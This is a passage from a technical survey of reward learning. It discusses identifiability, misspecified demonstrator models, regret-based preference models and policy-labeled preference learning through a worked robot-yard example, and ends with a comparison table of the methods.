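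The conclusions depend heavily on the declared limits. If the owner of the second robot declares only that C is within 1 of the best, p can be as low as 0.375, and below 0.4 the best route is A. If the owner is too generous and declares 0.3, p has to be at least 0.567, which rules out the true reward when the penalties are equal. The theory assumes that no declaration is too generous. Judging how far a demonstrator is from the best is harder than choosing between two runs, and may be difficult for someone who has never seen good behaviour.

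Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set. The set is guaranteed to shrink if the new demonstrator spends enough time on states and actions that nobody had visited and the declared limit is small enough. If earlier demonstrators covered 100 state-action pairs and the new one spends 20% of the time outside them, the limit has to be below 0.2/100, or 0.002. This figure is small partly because the method scales all rewards to sum to 1. A constant reward always remains feasible, so the method still needs a rule for avoiding uninformative rewards. In experiments on a grid and in fine-tuning a language model, the results agreed with the theory and the method did better than its rivals.

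### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

Skalse and colleagues assume that people produce data in exactly the way the learner expects, and acknowledge that this is unlikely. In *Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate analyse what happens when the learner's model of how people produce data is wrong. The yard example shows that only some of these errors do harm.

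Suppose the owner picks B over A 73% of the time. With β = 1, that implies a difference in return of 1. An observer who assumes β = 2 will infer a difference of 0.5. The same error affects every comparison, so it halves all the penalties and leaves the best route unchanged. The error matters when a method combines sources of evidence. If the observer has the right β for demonstrations and the wrong one for comparisons, the two sets of penalties conflict, and the fitted reward can be a poor compromise between them.

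A wrong discount factor does more damage. Suppose an expert with γ = 0.9 is indifferent between taking an extra step now and crossing a grass cell ten steps later. The later penalty counts for 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, of its full size, so a grass cell must be about 2.9 times as bad as a step. An observer who assumes no discounting will conclude that the two are equally bad. This mistaken reward still predicts the expert's choice correctly, so more data of the same kind can't correct the error. But in a yard where the grass is right outside the gate, a robot using that reward will cross a grass cell to save two steps, which the expert would never do.

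People may not discount at a constant rate. Somebody who would rather do a chore tomorrow than today may be indifferent between doing it in 30 or 31 days. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) shows that, in tasks that always end, such a demonstrator's behaviour determines the reward up to a modified version of potential shaping, provided the demonstrator anticipates their own changes of mind and makes the usual kind of random mistakes. Even an observer with the correct model of impatience is therefore left with a range of possible rewards, which differs from the range under the standard model.

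### Summed reward or regret

Most methods that learn from comparisons assume that people judge a clip by the sum of the rewards in it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that this is a poor model of people. In one example, the first clip ends with a car speeding towards a brick wall. In the second, a car escapes a likely crash and only scrapes the wall. The first clip has the higher total reward because its car hasn't hit anything yet, but most people would surely prefer the second.

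They propose that people judge by regret, which measures how far each action falls short of the best available one. When outcomes are certain, the regret of a clip is

(best possible return from its first state) − (reward in the clip + best possible return from its last state).

A clip of optimal actions has zero regret. The probability of preferring one clip to another is a logistic function of the difference in their regret, and the clip with lower regret is more likely to be preferred. When outcomes are random, regret is based on the expected result of each action, so buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

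The models can give different results for the yard. Let p = q = 1. One clip shows the robot crossing the two grass cells from the gate to the fork, and the other shows it crossing the first two paved cells of route A. Suppose the best continuation from there is to finish route A.

| | Gate to fork | Start of route A |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in the clip | −4 | −2 |
| Best return afterwards | −3 | −6 |
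| Best possible total | −7 | −8 |
| Regret | 0 | 1 |

A judge who sums rewards prefers the start of route A 88% of the time. A judge who uses regret prefers the clip that ends at the fork 73% of the time, because that clip leads to the best route.

When we fit summed rewards to the second judge's answers, the two clips differ only in the grass, because both have two steps. The fit therefore requires −2q = 1, so q = −0.5, which makes grass pleasant in the fitted model. With any positive step penalty, the robot will then go straight across the lawn. A network that also receives the robot's position could avoid this by learning a bonus for reaching the fork. With exact answers, that would be potential shaping of the true reward, and the robot would take route B in this yard, but in another yard the bonus would be in the wrong place.

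The two models make identical predictions when both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the task, and outcomes are certain. This problem therefore doesn't affect comparisons of complete routes across the yard, but it can affect comparisons of short clips like Christiano and colleagues'.

Knox and colleagues also prove that unlimited answers from a judge who goes by regret identify a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. Answers from a judge who goes by summed reward can fail to do so in three cases: when the judge makes no mistakes, when runs from the same state can have different lengths, and when clips consist of a single step. Skalse and colleagues found that noisy comparisons of clips leave almost nothing undetermined, but their result allows clips of any length, including empty ones. In practice the two clips usually have equal lengths. In the yard, such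 clips contain equal numbers of steps, so p cancels out. If the judge's answers determine that q = 1, the best route could still be A, B or C, depending on whether p is below 2/3, between 2/3 and 2, or above 2.

Knox and colleagues studied how people judge by training participants in a deterministic grid world and collecting their comparisons of pairs of clips. Regret predicted the answers better than summed reward did. Policies trained on rewards learned through the regret model also tended to perform better, with both human and artificial answers. These results are good evidence against treating summed reward as the default, but weaker evidence for regret in general, because someone who judges by regret has to know what the best action would have been. Participants with some training could plausibly know that on a grid, but a contractor watching one second of an unfamiliar Atari game may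 not.

The regret model measures each action against optimal play and assumes optimal play afterwards. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, object that clips come from many different policies, most of them far from optimal. If the robot takes route C after the clip that ends at the fork, Knox and colleagues' formula still gives the clip a regret of 0, because the robot could have taken route B. Cho and colleagues compare the best possible return, −7, with the return the robot's policy would achieve, −8, so each step in the clip has a regret of 1.

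A learner that doesn't know which policy produced a clip can mistake the effects of a bad policy for randomness in the environment. It may do so, for example, when one policy does well after turning left and another does badly after the same turn. Cho and colleagues therefore label every clip with its policy. Their method learns the best policy directly from the comparisons, without fitting a separate reward, and they report significant improvements on simulated robot-arm tasks with a fixed set of recordings.

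The label is easy to supply when the designer's own software generated the clips, and much harder for recordings of people. The judge also sees only the clip, so the robot's later turn towards C can influence the answer only if the judge expects it. The method may describe the quality of the data better without better describing how people compare clips.

### What the four families assume

The table groups the methods by the source of their features and the kind of evidence they use. Individual methods relax some of these requirements, usually by adding another.

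| | Given features, demonstrations | Learned features, demonstrations | Given features, comparisons | Learned features, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Source of features** | A designer's list | An algorithm or network, from inputs that a designer chose | A designer's list, or clusters of the robot's own readings | A network, from inputs that a designer chose and the judge's answers |
| **What the human must do** | Perform the task, preferably well | Perform the task, often many times or in varied places | Recognise the better of two attempts | Recognise the better of two attempts, often from short clips |
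| **Model of the environment** | Usually needed, to find the best policy for each reward | Needed by early methods; later ones let the agent practise instead | Not needed to fit the weights, but something must generate attempts | Not needed, but the agent must practise or have recordings |
| **Model of the human** | Optimal, or makes costly mistakes less often | The same, or simply worth imitating | Prefers the higher return, with or without random mistakes | Random mistakes that depend on summed reward or on regret |
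| **What stays undetermined** | A range of weights if the expert never errs; anything missing from the list | Potential shaping; which of several inputs matters if they always vary together; places the expert never went | Weights of features that never differ within a pair; overall scale if the judge never errs | A constant per step if clips have equal lengths; inputs that vary together; situations nobody has judged |
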